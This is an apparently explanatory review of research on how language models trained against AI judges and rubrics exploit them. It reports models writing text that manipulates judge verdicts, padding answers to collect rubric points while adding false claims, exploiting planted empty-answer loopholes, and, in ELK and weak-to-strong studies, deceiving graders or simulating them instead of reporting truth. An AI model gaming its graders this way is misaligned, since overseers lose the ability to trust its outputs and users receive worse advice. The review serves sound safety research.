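| Judge's size (parameters) | Wrong answers the judge accepts, before → after | Model's accuracy, before → after |
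|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 45% → 99% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 27% → 86% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 16% → 47% | 33% → 33% |

The judges never changed. The largest went from accepting one wrong answer in six to accepting almost half because the model's wrong answers had become more convincing. Size wasn't the only factor, since judges of 7 and 8 billion parameters from two other families ended up accepting 89% and 76% of wrong answers. Training the smaller model on the correct answers didn't clearly improve its accuracy either, so the judge may not be the reason it stayed at 33%. The larger model gained about 5 points when Wang rewarded correctness, but no judge produced a comparable lasting gain.

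For each of the three judges, Wang then classified 40 answers that the judge had accepted but the automatic checker had marked wrong. The first error was a calculation slip in 10 of the answers for the smallest judge, 12 for the middle one and 9 for the largest. Most of the rest used the wrong plan. For the largest judge, five of the 40 were correct answers that the checker had misread. These counts show no sign of a shift in the type of error, although a sample of 40 per judge could show only a large one.

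A second test did find a difference. Wang showed wrong answers that the training judges had accepted to a judge from another family, Llama 3.2 3B, that had played no part in training. A score of 0 means that this judge accepted them no more often than the starting model's wrong answers, and 1 means that it accepted all of them. Errors that had passed the smallest training judge scored 0.05 and −0.18 for the two models, while those that had passed the two larger judges scored between 0.07 and 0.36. The misread correct answers somewhat inflate the scores for the largest judge. Even so, errors that get past a stronger judge seem more likely to be accepted by an outside judge, although sorting them by type shows nothing unusual. Mahmoud and colleagues' categories could have missed such a change.

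Kenton and colleagues trained a model on difficult mathematics with a weaker model as its judge, then repeated the training after weakening the judge further by turning off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. The trained model exploited the weakened judge sooner but in similar ways, such as by writing text meant to sway the verdict. Even the original judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and grew more superficial, although nobody had retrained it. Unlike the physicians, who saw mostly good drafts, this judge had no memory of earlier answers, so the change must have come from the answers themselves.

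### A small judge that reasons

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a better judge can change the kind of error a model makes. The researchers, mostly at Meta, used GPT-OSS-120B as their gold judge, which was also the strong training judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment. It scored answers to a wide range of requests on a scale from 0 to 9, and the researchers trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others first wrote out their reasoning, which they had learned to do by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. The researchers then used each judge to train three small language models for up to 1,200 steps.

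With the judges that didn't reason, the models' scores from the training judge kept rising, often to the maximum of 9, while their scores from the gold judge followed the familiar curve, rising and then collapsing. Larger judges allowed a higher peak and delayed the collapse, but even the largest, with 14 billion parameters, didn't prevent it. Neither did a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

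When the reasoning judges were used for training, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then very quickly. A developer who trusted the gold judge would have concluded that the reasoning judges had solved the problem.

When the researchers read the answers of the most successful model, they found that it had stopped doing what users asked. Its answers contained text that manipulated the judge's verdict, and the same strategy appeared throughout the 100 examples they inspected. They rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to warn it about this trick, without success. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a popular public benchmark, even though that judge compared pairs of answers instead of scoring each one separately. On that benchmark, a model with 8 billion parameters beat Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in creative writing.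 Models trained from the other two starting points did less well.

The errors had moved into the gold judge's blind spot, and they had also increased overall, because useless answers replaced largely useful ones. But this was a blind spot of model judges, and anyone who had asked for an essay would have noticed that they hadn't received one. The experiment shows that errors can move to where the auditor doesn't see them, but it doesn't show that they become subtle.

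The agreement rates did not indicate that anything would go wrong. The table below gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge before it was used to train a model, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

| Training judge | Agreement with gold judge | Trained models' final scores from gold judge |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion parameters, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
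| The same, with rubrics written by the gold judge | 89.7 | Low |
| 4 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 85.9 | High |
| 8 billion, reasoning copied from the gold judge | 89.3 | High |
| 4 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 85.1 | Low |
| 8 billion, reasoning learned by trial and error | 86.0 | Low |

The two judges with 4 billion parameters agreed with the gold judge almost equally often, but the models trained with them had opposite results. Agreement rates are measured on answers that exist before training, and those answers probably did not include the trick that later succeeded. The same limitation applies to the earlier figures on how often medical judges agree with physicians.

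### Why the two results differ

With a stronger judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found fewer errors of the same kinds, while Liu and colleagues found a new kind of error. No experiment has varied the differences between the two set-ups one at a time, so explanations for the different results are partly guesswork.

The relation between the training judge and the gold judge seems to matter. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had learned to reason like the gold judge, and they probably acquired some of its weaknesses too. A trick that worked on the training judge then had a good chance of working on the gold judge. Judges that worked out their own way of reasoning didn't have this effect, even when they agreed with the gold judge nearly as often. Copying wasn't enough by itself, because judges that had copied shorter reasoning, of about 40 or 200 tokens instead of nearly 1,000, trained models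 that on average did worse with the gold judge. Liu and colleagues draw a more favourable lesson, that supervising a judge's reasoning in detail may be better than supervising its verdicts alone. Both could be true if a more careful judge blocks the easy tricks and leaves only those that also work on the gold judge.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) seems to contradict Liu and colleagues, but its results fit this explanation rather well. Raychev and colleagues trained models to write stories, using judges of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Larger judges generally led to better stories, as rated by a separate gold judge, even when the training judge was already bigger than the model it was training. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, reasoning judges produced worse models than judges that answered directly, although the reasoning judges were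 more accurate on a fixed test. In one pair of runs, the model trained with the direct judge peaked at 961 points on a chess-style rating scale, while the model trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 and then fell to 501.

Liu and colleagues' gold judge reasoned before answering, while Raychev and colleagues' did not. In both studies, the training judges that worked most like the gold judge produced the models it scored highest. Raychev and colleagues' reasoning judges had also learned by trial and error, the method that failed for Liu and colleagues. High scores may therefore reflect the resemblance between the training judge and the gold judge as much as the quality of the answers. If the same group of physicians supplies the verdicts that a judge learns from and later audits the trained model, the model could do well in their audit for the same reason.

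In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the panel was more independent. Its members came from three companies, and the training judges hadn't learned from any of the members. But one member, GPT-5.4, came from the same company as both training judges.

The form of the reward may also matter. When a judge gives a single score for overall quality, text that changes its general impression can change the whole score. With a rubric, the judge makes many separate decisions, each about something specific that the answer should contain. This protection is only partial, since Mahmoud and colleagues' judges read all the criteria for an answer at once, so one manipulative passage might have influenced every decision. Rubrics also failed to protect Liu and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter judge, but there they only informed an overall score.

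Liu and colleagues also trained for longer. Their models' scores rose sharply after 700 steps or more, while Mahmoud and colleagues' main runs ended at 475. The two studies used steps of different sizes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable, but Mahmoud and colleagues may have stopped too early to see a sudden change. They also applied a small penalty for moving away from the starting model, which Liu and colleagues normally left out.

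Mahmoud and colleagues' measure might have missed a trick like the one Liu and colleagues found, because it counts a credit as exploitation only if every panel member rejects it. The model trained with the strong judge probably didn't find such a trick, since it should then have scored far above 32% on HealthBench, where GPT-4.1 was again the judge. Another problem did occur, because it satisfied rubrics that left out important faults.

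The two results are compatible because the judges improved in different ways. A judge that is better at applying specific criteria can remove errors of all kinds, at least for a few hundred training steps. If the judge is instead better at forming an overall impression, long enough training can still exploit it, and a reference grader that forms impressions in the same way may not detect this. Expert grading with rubrics is closer to the first case, while training a model to imitate experts' preferences between whole answers is closer to the second.

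### Closing one loophole at a time

Another way to make a judge stronger is to fix a particular weakness. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested what happens after such a fix. They used mathematics problems and 14 kinds of empty answer, such as a bare claim to be correct. These answers contain no solution, but some judges accept them. The model being trained almost never wrote such answers on its own, so the researchers first taught it to write each kind at a low rate.

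They predicted that the model would first exploit the weakness with the highest *exposure*, which is how often the model writes that kind of answer multiplied by how often the judge accepts it. Each training step used 256 answers. If 4% are of a kind the judge accepts half the time, the model gets about five undeserved rewards per step. If 1% are of a kind the judge accepts 90% of the time, it gets about two. The model should therefore exploit the first kind before the second, even though the judge is worse at rejecting the second.

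In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, the kind with the highest exposure came first every time, while the kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six. The judge's overall accuracy also predicted exploitation poorly. The model exploited the more accurate of two related judges (97.9% against 93.3%) in all three runs on hard problems, but the less accurate one in only one of three.

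The researchers then repeated four runs with one kind of empty answer blocked. In two of them they blocked the kind that the judge accepted most often, but the model had been using a different kind and exploited it again. In the other two they blocked the kind that the model had exploited first. Exploitation then began 10 steps later in one run and 20 steps later in the other, out of 300 steps, through another kind of empty answer.

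This experiment is the most direct demonstration that errors can move when a judge improves, but it is very artificial. It used a small model, planted errors and only four runs, and none of the empty answers would fool a person. But the mechanism doesn't depend on those details. When a physician starts checking answers for kidney risks, answers that omit them no longer earn the reward they did. If the model can't write a correct answer, training then favors the wrong answer with the next-highest reward.

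The model's ability to write a correct answer appears to be decisive here, as it was in the programming experiment. Lyu and colleagues compared 12 pairs of runs that differed in the difficulty of the problems. In seven pairs, the model exploited the judge only on hard problems, and it never exploited the judge only on easy ones. On hard problems, an accepted empty answer is often the only one in its group to receive a reward, so training reinforces it about 2.6 times as strongly.

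Exposure also suggests why a better grader may need a different kind of test. Qwen3.6 35B, one of the most capable judges in the study, rejected almost every kind of empty answer on almost every problem, but accepted one kind 85% of the time. Its false positive rate averaged only about 6% across all 14 kinds, which hid this weakness.

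## Errors that the experts' criteria leave out

A judge can apply every criterion in a rubric correctly and still reward a wrong answer if no criterion covers the error. The physician who wrote the rubric might notice the error at once, but no physician reads the answer during training, so the error goes undetected.

### Scoring advice about a nosebleed

Mahmoud and colleagues use the weighted sum introduced earlier, but allow penalties and scale the score so that it always falls between 0 and 1:

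score = (weights of required items present + weights of listed errors avoided) / sum of all weights

Penalties have negative weights, but the formula uses their absolute values, so avoiding an error weighted −5 earns 5 points. In a hypothetical example, someone asks how to stop a nosebleed, and a model writes a short answer and a long one.

| The answer includes | Weight | Short answer | Long answer |
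|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning forward | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Pinching the soft part of the nose for ten minutes | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| When to get urgent help | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| A warning that blood thinners can prolong the bleeding | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Not blowing the nose afterwards | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Tilting the head back (penalty) | −5 | 5 (avoided) | 5 (avoided) |
| Score | | 20/25 = 80% | 25/25 = 100% |

The short answer has three sentences, one for each of the first three items. The long answer repeats them and adds seven more. Two of these cover the items the short answer leaves out, and four describe the blood vessels of the nose, which is accurate but doesn't help someone who is bleeding. The last recommends aspirin if the nose is sore afterwards. This is bad advice because aspirin makes bleeding more likely, but the answer loses no points for it, since the rubric only penalizes advice to tilt the head back.

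The model writes without access to the rubric, so it can't add only the sentences that earn points. Suppose each extra sentence has a one-in-ten chance of earning 3 points and a one-in-ten chance of being false. On average, ten extra sentences then earn 3 points and add one false statement. Writing more therefore raises the expected score unless the penalty for a false statement is at least 3 points.

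### The same judges without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues tested for this problem in the model they had trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The three judges on their reference panel compared the trained model's answers with the original model's on 500 questions. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they judged without them.

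Without the rubrics, they also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the scale for factual correctness, a score of 5 meant one or two false claims and a 3 meant three or four, so the trained model's answers contained perhaps one more false claim each. The judges had instructions to pay special attention to false claims and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions probably contributed to the overall verdict. They seem right for medical advice, but a judge with other instructions might have preferred the trained model.

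A stronger judge reduced the loss of quality but did not eliminate it. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

### Points for including things

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the cause is what the rubrics rewarded. They had a language model sort 12,956 criteria into *presence criteria*, which reward an answer for containing something, and *absence criteria*, which reward it for avoiding something. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%.

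Criteria that required the judge to check whether the answer was true carried only 3.6% of the weight. Each question had about 26 criteria, so this is slightly less than the weight of one average criterion. An answer that failed every accuracy check could make up the loss by including one more fact.

During training, the model's success on presence criteria rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its success on absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. It gained most on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. On specific facts, which carried about half the weight, it rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. A model needs no knowledge of the illness to add "consult a doctor" to almost any answer, so it makes sense that disclaimers improved faster than facts.

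The answers also nearly tripled in length, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among answers to the same question from different stages of training, those that met more presence criteria tended to make more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false was unrelated to the number of presence criteria met (−0.01).

The model's answers could therefore get worse even if each claim is as likely to be true as before. If 10% of claims are false and an answer grows from 10 claims to 28, the expected number of false claims rises from 1 to 2.8. If the errors are independent, the chance that the answer has no false claims falls from 35% to 5%.

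Longer answers are also harder to audit. At about 240 words a minute, the average answer took a minute and a half to read before training and four minutes after it. The physician in the earlier example, who had four minutes per answer, would have no time left to check the average answer after training.

This evidence has several limits. Language models generated the rubrics, and experts might have written better ones. The judges were also models, so they may have missed errors a physician would have caught, or objected to things a physician would accept. The researchers ran each set-up only once. They also didn't retrain the model with a different balance of criteria, so their explanation rests on correlations.

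### What physicians put in their rubrics

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical conversations, shows what experts include when they write the criteria themselves. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 physicians across 60 countries created it. It contains 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation, according to *ClinConsensus*. Criteria can have positive or negative weights. Most are specific to one conversation, but 34 *consensus criteria*, such as whether an answer makes an emergency referral clear, apply to many.

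Mahmoud and colleagues sorted HealthBench's physician-written criteria in the same way. Presence criteria carried 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%, about 2.6 times the share that absence criteria had in the machine-generated rubrics. This suggests that expert-written criteria create the same incentive in a weaker form, but it doesn't show what would happen if someone trained a model on them.

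The trained model also got worse on HealthBench's questions, but by less. Its factual correctness fell by 0.42 points and its overall rating by 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues consider this consistent with HealthBench's rubrics being better balanced. But that balance can't explain the smaller drop, because the model had trained on the machine-generated rubrics and the judges rated its answers without seeing any rubric. The questions themselves may be the reason.

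### Missing criteria or a forgiving sum

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that training can raise a model's score on one set of physician-written criteria and lower it on another. The researchers trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, on machine-generated medical rubrics and tested it on HealthBench, again with a language model as the judge. Its score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on the criteria specific to each conversation but fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on the consensus criteria. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both consensus criteria for that case, one of which was that the answer shouldn't bury the referral in verbose text.

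The researchers think Mahmoud and colleagues put too much blame on missing criteria. They think the main problem is that a weighted sum lets a model make up for a missed critical decision with easy points elsewhere. To test this, they edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a paraphrase changed it.

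They then retrained the model with the same criteria, word for word, but sorted them into a few groups and gave points for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. The consensus score after training was 34.9 instead of 26.0. Having the judge score the whole list at once gave 36.7. Limiting the model to shorter answers gave 27.1, so length alone wasn't the problem.

This is better evidence of a cause than the correlations, but it accounts for only about a third of the fall from 54.1. Missing criteria could explain part of the rest, since the researchers also found that responses lost no points for recommending a needless, risky test, which no criterion forbade. In their full method, a language model gives each group a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's points. These conditions raised the score by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between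 runs.

The problem also doesn't always occur. After training on writing tasks, two model judges without rubrics almost always preferred the trained model. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%, so a single model judge's verdicts can be very weak evidence.

### Why failures are harder to list

An expert who writes a rubric usually has an ideal answer in mind and can list what it contains. There are many more ways to get the answer wrong. A drug may have only one correct dose, but an answer can give any number of wrong doses, recommend the wrong drug, invent a study or put the only urgent sentence where the reader will miss it. To write criteria for these errors, the expert would have to guess which ones a model will make, and they keep changing as the model is trained.

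Experts can be quite good at writing penalties for familiar mistakes. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu et al., 2025) includes an expert's rubric for a chemical synthesis problem. Six of its 20 criteria are penalties, and they make up 41% of the weight, ignoring minus signs. But the penalties are very specific. One is for building a six-carbon ring from too few carbons, and another is for claiming that a certain reaction forms only one double bond. A model that makes a different mistake loses only the points for any required steps it leaves out.

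A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" covers every factual error in principle, but the judge must work out which statements are incorrect without the expert's knowledge. Broad criteria are difficult for people too. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) found that physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases about whether an answer met a consensus criterion. Disagreement was more common when the question lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but no more common when the medicine was uncertain.

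Exhaustive lists of criteria can also include far more than a good answer would. For *ClinConsensus*, physicians from leading hospitals answered 285 cases, and other physicians graded the answers on 30 criteria per case. The physicians' answers met only 34% of the criteria, while the 11 language models in the benchmark averaged between 40% and 52% according to a fairly strict model judge. A rubric on which doctors score 34% gives a large advantage to anyone who writes more, although the models may also have given better answers.

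### Adding criteria during training

If experts can't foresee how a model will fail, someone could watch it during training and add criteria as new faults appear. Rezaei and colleagues automated this. At each step, a language model compares eight pairs of answers, each with one answer from the model in training and one from an earlier version. It looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover, including signs that an answer is exploiting the rubric, and adds criteria for them to the original ones.

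The researchers give a mathematical argument for adding criteria. If true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, some of which the rubric omits, then

‖ideal update − actual update‖ ≤ M × total weight of omitted criteria

where an update is the change that a training step makes to the model, and M depends on the model. If the missing criteria have a total weight of 10 and someone adds criteria worth 6, the largest possible error falls by 60%. This works only if the new criteria belong in the true list and have the right weights. It also assumes that quality is a sum, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives some reason to doubt.

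Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 1,864 science and mathematics problems with rubrics written by experts. A judge without the rubric then compared its answers with the original model's:

| Training rubric | Score on expert rubrics | Wins against original model |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 33.6 | 31.9% |
| Machine-written, fixed | 37.1 | 46.4% |
| Expert-written, fixed | 39.2 | 51.8% |
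| Expert-written, with additions (compared with original model) | 41.4 | 61.0% |
| Expert-written, with additions (compared with previous step) | 41.5 | 56.5% |

A win required the same verdict with the answers in either order, which is why the untrained model won less than half the time against itself. The fixed expert rubrics did better than the machine-written ones and didn't make the answers worse, according to the judge. This is the most direct evidence here about training on experts' criteria, and it is encouraging. But the judge's instructions told it to consider depth and level of detail, among other things, which may have favoured the kind of answer that rubrics produce, although they also told it to ignore length.

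Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, tested added criteria in conditions much closer to those of Mahmoud and colleagues, with the same model, the same collection of machine-generated medical rubrics and the same instructions for judging without a rubric. They also tried other remedies:

| Reward | Wins against original model | Sentences both correct and necessary | Average length (characters) |
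|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 46.6% | 2,432 |
| Fixed rubric | 3.1% | 25.5% | 9,195 |
| Criteria added during training | 10.6% | 26.8% | 8,736 |
| Two general criteria added (correct, necessary) | 4.3% | 27.6% | 8,457 |
| More weight on absence criteria | 8.5% | 24.2% | 9,106 |
| Rubric combined with a check of every sentence | 68.0% | 53.2% | 3,533 |

Adding criteria helped a little, but the judge still preferred the original model most of the time. One likely reason is that a new criterion such as "avoids unnecessary detail" is only one item in a long list, so a model can fail it and still gain more points from the extra detail than it loses. The new criteria also come from differences between two answers, so they miss any mistake that both versions of the model make, including mistakes that predate training.

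The size of these differences depends heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues tested one variant that won 14.3% of comparisons when the judge used the instructions from Mahmoud and colleagues, and 65.2% when it used those from Rezaei and colleagues. The difference in instructions could explain much of the apparent conflict between the two tests of added criteria, although the rubrics and subjects also differed.

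Other groups are trying related methods. *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria in response to the model's errors, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) ignores some criteria at random at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training. Shan and Shao warn that when the criteria and the model change together, the criteria may drift from their original purpose. Experts who approved the first version of a rubric may therefore not have approved the version that shaped the final model.

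The most successful reward in the table, which Ryu and colleagues propose, doesn't depend on a list of possible failures. A judge checks whether each sentence is correct and whether it contributes enough to meeting the rubric. The share of sentences that pass both checks is the answer's *precision*, and the reward combines it with *coverage*, the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

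reward = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

If we treat the nosebleed scores as coverage, the short answer has 100% precision and 80% coverage, for a reward of 0.89. Only five of the long answer's ten sentences are correct and useful, so it has 50% precision and 100% coverage, for a reward of 0.67. The short answer now gets the higher reward, even though nobody wrote a criterion about aspirin.

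The method needs a judge that can identify aspirin as a bad idea, and it creates a new problem when a rubric omits something important. Suppose the model adds a correct warning that repeated nosebleeds on one side need a doctor's examination. No criterion mentions this, so the method treats the sentence as unnecessary and lowers the reward, whereas an ordinary rubric would just give it no points.

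## Errors that lie beyond the experts' knowledge

A developer can add a missing criterion once an expert notices the gap, and a well-informed judge can reject a false sentence that no criterion covers. Neither remedy works for an error that no available expert would recognise. If the medical profession hasn't yet discovered a drug interaction, physicians will approve answers that omit it, however much time they have to review them. Better experts can recognise more errors, but the model's remaining errors may then be ones that they too would miss.

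### A diamond that may not be there

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gives the best-known version of this argument. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond by operating the devices in a vault. Part of the AI predicts what the vault's camera would show under a given plan, and people rate the plan by the predicted video. A plan that replaces the diamond with a convincing fake gets a good rating, because the video still appears to show a diamond. Yet the AI must in some sense have information about the swap, or it couldn't have predicted the video.

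One obvious solution is to train the AI to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using cases where people are sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two ways it might learn to answer. A *direct translator* reports the AI's own information about the vault in human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the plan. The two give the same answer and receive the same reward in every case that people judge correctly. Their answers differ only when a plan fools people. If the training data contains such a mistake, the simulator repeats it and receives more reward than the translator.

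A model that learns from physicians could learn to report either what the evidence implies or what a physician would conclude from it. On questions that physicians get right, the two answers are the same, so the physicians' verdicts can't show which one the model has learned to report.

### Three ways to improve the grader

Christiano and colleagues look for training data that would make the simulator fail. They first consider having a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool the other graders, and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A model that simulates this observer loses reward, but it could simulate a more diligent observer who checks all hundred flaws. That model would answer every training question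 correctly and still miss an attack based on a fact about transistors that nobody knows. Similarly, physicians who plant errors in medical answers to test their colleagues can only plant errors they can think of.

AI assistants might help by teaching the graders new science, but if the developer's budget is limited, even honest assistants may be unable to teach everything the model has learned. A neural network may need far fewer resources to learn something from data than anyone would need to explain it. For example, predicting how a protein folds may take far less computing than explaining why it folds that way.

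The most speculative proposal is to search directly for the changes to people's understanding of the world that would most improve their predictions. But the understanding that predicts best might not include anything recognisable as a diamond or a robber, so graders who adopted it could predict the video very well and still be unable to say whether the diamond was there.

These are worst cases by design, because Christiano and colleagues reject a strategy as soon as they can describe one plausible way for it to fail, without estimating how likely that is. Each improvement also lets graders judge more situations correctly, so the errors beyond their knowledge could become very rare. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about finding a solution, although later proposals ran into similar trouble. One counterexample in the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* is a human simulator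 so well disguised that the proposed tests can't distinguish it from a direct translator.

### Occasional mistakes and patterned ones

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that the result of training depends on whether graders make mistakes during it. If graders are always right during training but would be wrong on some other questions, training may produce either an honest model or one that simulates the graders, and the reward doesn't determine which. If they make mistakes in training that follow a learnable pattern, every sufficiently capable model will simulate the graders.

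Experts do make patterned mistakes, but the second result applies only to a "sufficiently capable" model, meaning one that would earn the highest possible reward under any change of circumstances. Real models learn from a limited number of examples and can easily miss a rare pattern. Christiano and colleagues suggest that if 10,000 examples are enough to teach a model to be honest, an error rate well below one in 10,000 should do no harm.

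Physicians who grade answers in a few minutes won't get near that rate. But a developer could penalise only answers that graders are confident are wrong, use another AI to point out possible mistakes by the graders, and recheck the few examples that most influence the model. Christiano and colleagues thought such methods were promising, and worried more about the case where graders make no mistakes and training still produces the simulator.

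### A grader who opens the citations

Graders can also go wrong because they see only part of what the model did. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse what RLHF rewards in this situation. Let G be the true worth of what the model did, and G_obs the worth that a grader estimates from the part they saw. The grader can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

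underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

The developer wants the model with the highest average G, but training favours the model with the highest average G_obs. Unless one model is best by both standards, the model that training favours has a higher average G_obs − G than the one the developer wants, which requires more overestimation, less underestimation, or both.

Lang and colleagues name two failures that can result. In *deceptive inflation*, graders overestimate the model more than they would overestimate the best possible model, and they also rate it higher. In *overjustification*, graders underestimate the model less than they would underestimate the best possible model, but its work is worth less because it has given something up to make a good impression. Neither definition requires intent to deceive.

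In an invented example, a model reviews the evidence for a drug that worked in one trial and failed in another. A purely positive review would be worth 10 if it were accurate. An accurate review of this mixed evidence is worth 6 because it gives doctors less guidance, and a misleading review is worth 0. A layperson reads only the review. An expert also opens the studies it cites, but doesn't see which studies the model found but left out. The expert thinks there is a 35% chance that a positive review with genuine citations leaves out something important, so values it at 6.5.

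| What the model does | True worth | Layperson's estimate | Expert's estimate | Expert's estimate with the search record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports both trials | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Invents a second successful trial | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Leaves out the failed trial | 0 | 8 | 6.5 | 0 |

Training on the layperson's estimates favours inventing a trial. The expert catches the invented trial, so training on the expert's estimates favours leaving out the failed trial, which is a form of deceptive inflation. An expert who also has the search record would notice the omission, so training on that expert's estimates would favour the accurate review.

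If the expert instead thought there was more than a 40% chance of an omission, they would value the positive review at less than 6 and prefer the accurate one, even without the search record. But a suspicious expert also undervalues positive reviews of drugs that have no failed trials. A short review of such a drug is worth 10, but an expert who suspects an omission with 35% probability values it at 6.5. If the model pastes its entire search record into the review, the expert can see that nothing is missing, but the padding lowers the review's worth to 7. The expert's estimate rises from 6.5 to 7 while the true worth falls from 10 to 7, which is overjustification. This happens whenever the expert's suspicion is above 30%, so an expert at 35% gets omissions about drugs with failed trials and padding about drugs without them. A developer could avoid both problems by giving the expert the record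 separately, if the expert has time to read it.

Another possible solution is to account for the grader's beliefs when interpreting their feedback. Lang and colleagues tried this in four small simulations of an assistant that installs software. Ordinary RLHF missed the best choice in all four, while the adjusted method found it in three. In the fourth, the assistant still hid an error message because the feedback was equally compatible with the grader wanting errors hidden. The method also needs an accurate model of what the grader believes, which nobody has for real physicians.

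Lang and colleagues' theorem compares the trained model with the best possible model, not with the model before training. If answers are either right or wrong and graders either approve or reject them, average overestimation is the share of all answers that are wrong but approved. The theorem allows this share to be higher than the best possible model's but lower than it was before training. It therefore doesn't show that training causes a net rise in errors that graders miss.

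Showing experts more information also won't help if they can't interpret it. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a drone that sends its operator all its laser measurements of the surroundings. The operator has the same data as the drone's AI, but can't tell from it how far away anything is.

### Models that learn from weaker models

A few experiments have tested whether a model's errors are concentrated where its supervisor lacks knowledge. They build on *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), in which OpenAI researchers trained strong language models on labels from weaker ones to simulate humans supervising an AI that knows more than they do. The strong models often outperformed their supervisors.

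*Super(ficial)-alignment* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) used this set-up to study where the strong model's errors fall. A weak model was trained on 4,000 human judgments of which of two replies was less harmful, then labelled another 4,000 pairs to train a strong model. The researchers repeated the training with a competing goal, such as being helpful, and looked at the cases that the strong model got wrong only when this goal was added. They measured what share of these new errors involved cases that the strong model "knew" and the weak one didn't. A model counted as knowing a case if, after training on human judgments, it chose the right answer with at least 75% confidence.

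In the first set of experiments, where models scored replies, around 20% or more of the new errors fell on cases that the stronger model knew and its supervisor didn't. This share sometimes exceeded 50% when the supervisor was the weakest model, and it rose with the gap between the two models. Chance would explain part of the rise, because a stronger model knows more cases that the supervisor doesn't. If such cases make up 30% of the test, 30% of new errors would fall on them by chance. Yang and colleagues checked this for one supervisor and found that the share of errors grew faster than the share of cases. They concluded that stronger models are more prone to deceiving weak supervisors.

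A more mundane explanation is that a supervisor's labels are least reliable where it is unsure, so they do the least to counteract the competing goal there. Yang and colleagues found that training only on the supervisor's correct and confident labels didn't help. This result doesn't rule out the explanation, because the method removes all the labels where the supervisor is unsure, leaving even less to counteract the competing goal.

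Either explanation is relevant to expert grading, because developers also train models to be quick, friendly and brief. If an expert can't tell whether a detail matters, the reward for brevity may determine whether the model includes it. The evidence is weaker when there is no competing goal. Yang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in that case, but they call it ambiguous because the supervisor's wrong labels could have caused it directly. They also found that adding a model of intermediate strength between the weak and strong models reduced the problem somewhat.

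In a follow-up, *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) tested eight combinations of training method and data and found that the size of the effect varied widely. They measured the share of the strong model's errors in which the strong model was confident and the weak model was unsure. This share was 45.7% in one combination, 16.2% in the next highest, and 4% or less in five of the eight. In all four matched comparisons, it was higher when the strong model learned by reinforcement than when it learned by imitation.

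This seems to suggest that training on rewards moves errors into the supervisor's blind spot, but the measure counts only confident errors, so a model that is never confident would score zero wherever its errors were. Osooli and colleagues found that the score rose with the spread of the strong model's confidence, which partly follows from how they defined the score. They describe their results as exploratory.

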